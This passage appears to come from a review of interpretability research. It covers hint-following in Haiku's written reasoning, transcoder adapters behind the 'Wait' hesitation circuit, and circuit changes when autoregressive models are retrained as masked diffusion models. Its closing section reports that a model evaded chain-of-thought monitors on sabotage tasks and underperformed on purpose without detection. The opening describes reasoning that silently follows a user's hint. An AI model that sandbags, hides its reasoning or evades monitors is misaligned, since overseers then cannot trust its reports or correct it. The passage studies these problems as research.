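They also changed the number the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had given. On the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the right answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run this test, so detecting that an answer depends on a hint doesn't require a graph. The graph also shows how the model used the hint, through a division by 5 where the written steps contain only a multiplication.

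The graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the hint, because attention patterns are frozen, though features for flattery or for using hints may be involved. The later method by Kamath and colleagues might fill this gap. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose these prompts, so an auditor who doesn't know which step is false would have a harder task.

### Learning only what training changed

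Haiku wrote just a few steps in these examples. Developers train reasoning models to write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what this training adds by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made the second model by training the first on 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model, R1.

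An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer. A transcoder adapter learns only the difference between the layer before training and the same layer afterwards:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, T is the adapter, and the target is the reasoning model. If the base layer writes (2, 1) for some input and the reasoning model's layer writes (2, 1.5), the adapter only has to write (0, 0.5). The adapter's features therefore describe only computation that the base layer didn't already do.

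Researchers had earlier used crosscoders to compare what two models represent. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models' activations, and researchers then look for features that only one model uses. Some had compared base and reasoning models this way at selected layers and found features that produce certain reasoning behaviours when used for steering. An adapter instead models how the computation in the two models' MLP layers differs.

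Hu and colleagues put an adapter with 8,192 features in each of the model's 28 layers, about 229,000 features in total. They trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts to match the reasoning model's predictions and internal states. They also fed states from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalised any difference in predictions. Without this penalty, the internal states looked just as similar, but the layers of the two models were less interchangeable.

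To test the adapters, the researchers built a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings but the base model's MLP layers. They then added the adapters to it. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
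| Hybrid with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLP layers | 8.5% |

The last row gives a rough limit on what any adapter could achieve with this training data. The densest adapters come close to it with an average of 10 active features per layer and token, whereas a full transcoder typically needs 20 to 200.

The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Models with adapters wrote replies about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on the easier problems to 13,000 on the hardest. The hybrid without adapters wrote about 1,200 tokens and showed little sign of reasoning. New attention weights are therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, but they could still be necessary, since every model with adapters also had them.

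The adapters are less stable than the original. The version that Hu and colleagues used for circuits, which had 1.4 active features per layer and token, degenerated into repetition in 8.3% of its replies, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

A language model sorted 7,000 of this version's features by the text that activates them. It labelled about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as specific to reasoning models. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more by adding knowledge of these technical subjects than ways to reason. But all the text samples came from reasoning about mathematics, code and science, which gave technical features many chances to appear. The number of features in a group is also a poor guide to the size of its effect.

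### The circuit behind "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" and then reconsider. Hu and colleagues traced one case on a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 56, and b is 21 or 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model with adapters correctly gave the sum as 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

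The attribution graph for "Wait" covers only the difference between the two models and treats the base model's computation as a medium through which the adapter features act on each other. It has three main parts:

- Hesitation features raise the logits of words such as "Wait" directly. Their inputs come mostly from the tokens of the text by way of the base model's own layers, and very few come from other adapter features.
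- Template features are active on the fixed formatting tokens of the prompt, and feed the hesitation features.
- Earlier hesitation words in the reply also raise the logit of "Wait". The researchers think that this is ordinary copying by induction in the base model.

The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the answer "70" and no features for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

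To test this account, Hu and colleagues selected two groups of features by fixed rules. The 4,812 hesitation features had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. The 811 template features had nearly all their strongest examples at one position in the template. Together, the two groups make up 2.4% of the adapter features. The researchers removed them from the full set of adapters and, in a separate test, added them to the hybrid.

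| Adapter features in the model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation features | 1.5 |
| All except hesitation and template features | 0.5 |
| None | near 0 |
| Only template features | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Only hesitation and template features | 8.2 |

The drop after removal is unsurprising, because the rule selected features that promote these words. The last three rows are better evidence. If the two groups worked independently, adding both should give a rate of about 1.7, but it gave 8.2. The template features therefore seem to switch on the hesitation features, much as dialogue features switch on the "can't answer" features in Haiku. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

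Removing both groups cut the average reply from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not change on three of the four tests. On the hardest, a 30-question competition, it fell from 26% to 20%, or about two questions. The researchers also suppressed the features in the reasoning model itself, but only at half strength because full strength made the text incoherent. The replies again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly.

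In this model, "Wait" is poor evidence that the network has detected a mistake. The word may still be useful, because once it is in the text the model has to continue from it and may check its work. The result is partly gating and partly rewiring, since training added new features that promote hesitation, but these rely on representations and copying that the base model already had.

### Retraining for masked diffusion

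After reasoning training, a language model still predicts each token from the ones before it. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied the more drastic change of retraining such a model as a masked diffusion model, which costs less than training one from scratch. A masked diffusion model starts with masks in place of the missing tokens and fills them in over one or more steps, using the text on both sides.

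The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-Base-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. The second model in each pair is a diffusion model made from the first. Two of the four tasks can be solved from the earlier text alone: the indirect-object task, and naming a year later than one in the prompt. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24. In infilling, it supplies a missing phrase that fits the words before and after it.

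For each model and task, Kong and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the 1,000 most important edges. They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index and calculated the average layer of each circuit, weighted by importance. If layer 2 had three times the importance of layer 10 and no other layer mattered, the average would be 4.

| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen and Dream | Edge overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Average layer, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
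|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The researchers conclude that retraining preserved much of the old circuit for the indirect-object task and largely replaced the one for Countdown. Qwen's and Dream's lists of 1,000 edges share about 324 edges on the indirect-object task and only 16 on Countdown. Ablation suggests that the shared edges matter for the indirect-object task, since removing them lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at about 92%.

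On Countdown, ablating the most important parts of layers 2 to 8 in the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. Ablating random or later parts left accuracy at 89.4%. Both diffusion models solved less than half of the full set of Countdown problems, so the 91.2% presumably comes from an easier selection.

The edge overlaps support the conclusion less well than the layer positions do. Between Qwen and Dream, infilling kept more edges than the indirect-object task, even though the infilling circuit moved about ten layers earlier. By Pandere and colleagues' thresholds, every edge overlap in the table would count as low. The base and instruct models they compared had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.47 among the top 1,000 edges. Diffusion retraining may therefore change connections more than instruction tuning does, though the models and tasks differ.

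Edge overlap also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. With a harder corruption of the indirect-object prompts, one overlap was 0.390. Even the shift in layers is uncertain for infilling. The main result for Dream, which used three filling steps, was a shift of about ten layers, but a check with two and four steps gave a shift of only about three layers.

The diffusion models also seem to spread computation across more components. In the indirect-object task, the logit lens associates some important heads in Qwen strongly with names such as "Dan". It associates important components in Dream with words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin", and no single component dominates. As before, the logit lens gives only suggestive evidence of what these components do.

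The same retraining gave different results on different tasks, so the new objective alone can't explain which circuits survived. As a working explanation, Kong and colleagues suggest that a model keeps old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises where it needs information from both sides. The retraining changed the objective, the way the model receives and fills in text, the data and the course of training all at once, so they don't attribute the results to any one change.

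A useful control would train the original model further on the same data with next-token prediction. If its Countdown circuit also moved to early layers, the data would explain the shift better than the objective. The comparison also covers only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the Countdown set, so it leaves out the problems that only the diffusion model can solve, where a new mechanism should matter most.

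### How far developers can rely on written reasoning

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Haiku 3.5 dates from 2024, and the others have about 7 billion parameters. The reasoning model that Hu and colleagues studied also learned from a larger model's transcripts, so its circuits may differ from those that reinforcement learning produces in the largest models.

Developers' statements about those models have become less confident. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called low control reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning text is less able to hide something from a monitor. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was easier to instruct about its reasoning text, harder to monitor, and less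 likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning.

When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text and reported that Astra was better aligned overall than Sol. It still concluded that auditors need methods for examining more than the chain of thought.

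OpenAI's latest statement, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), examines how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt is a small example of the first ability. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve that ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase the second. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

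Tests outside the company support the same conclusion. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.
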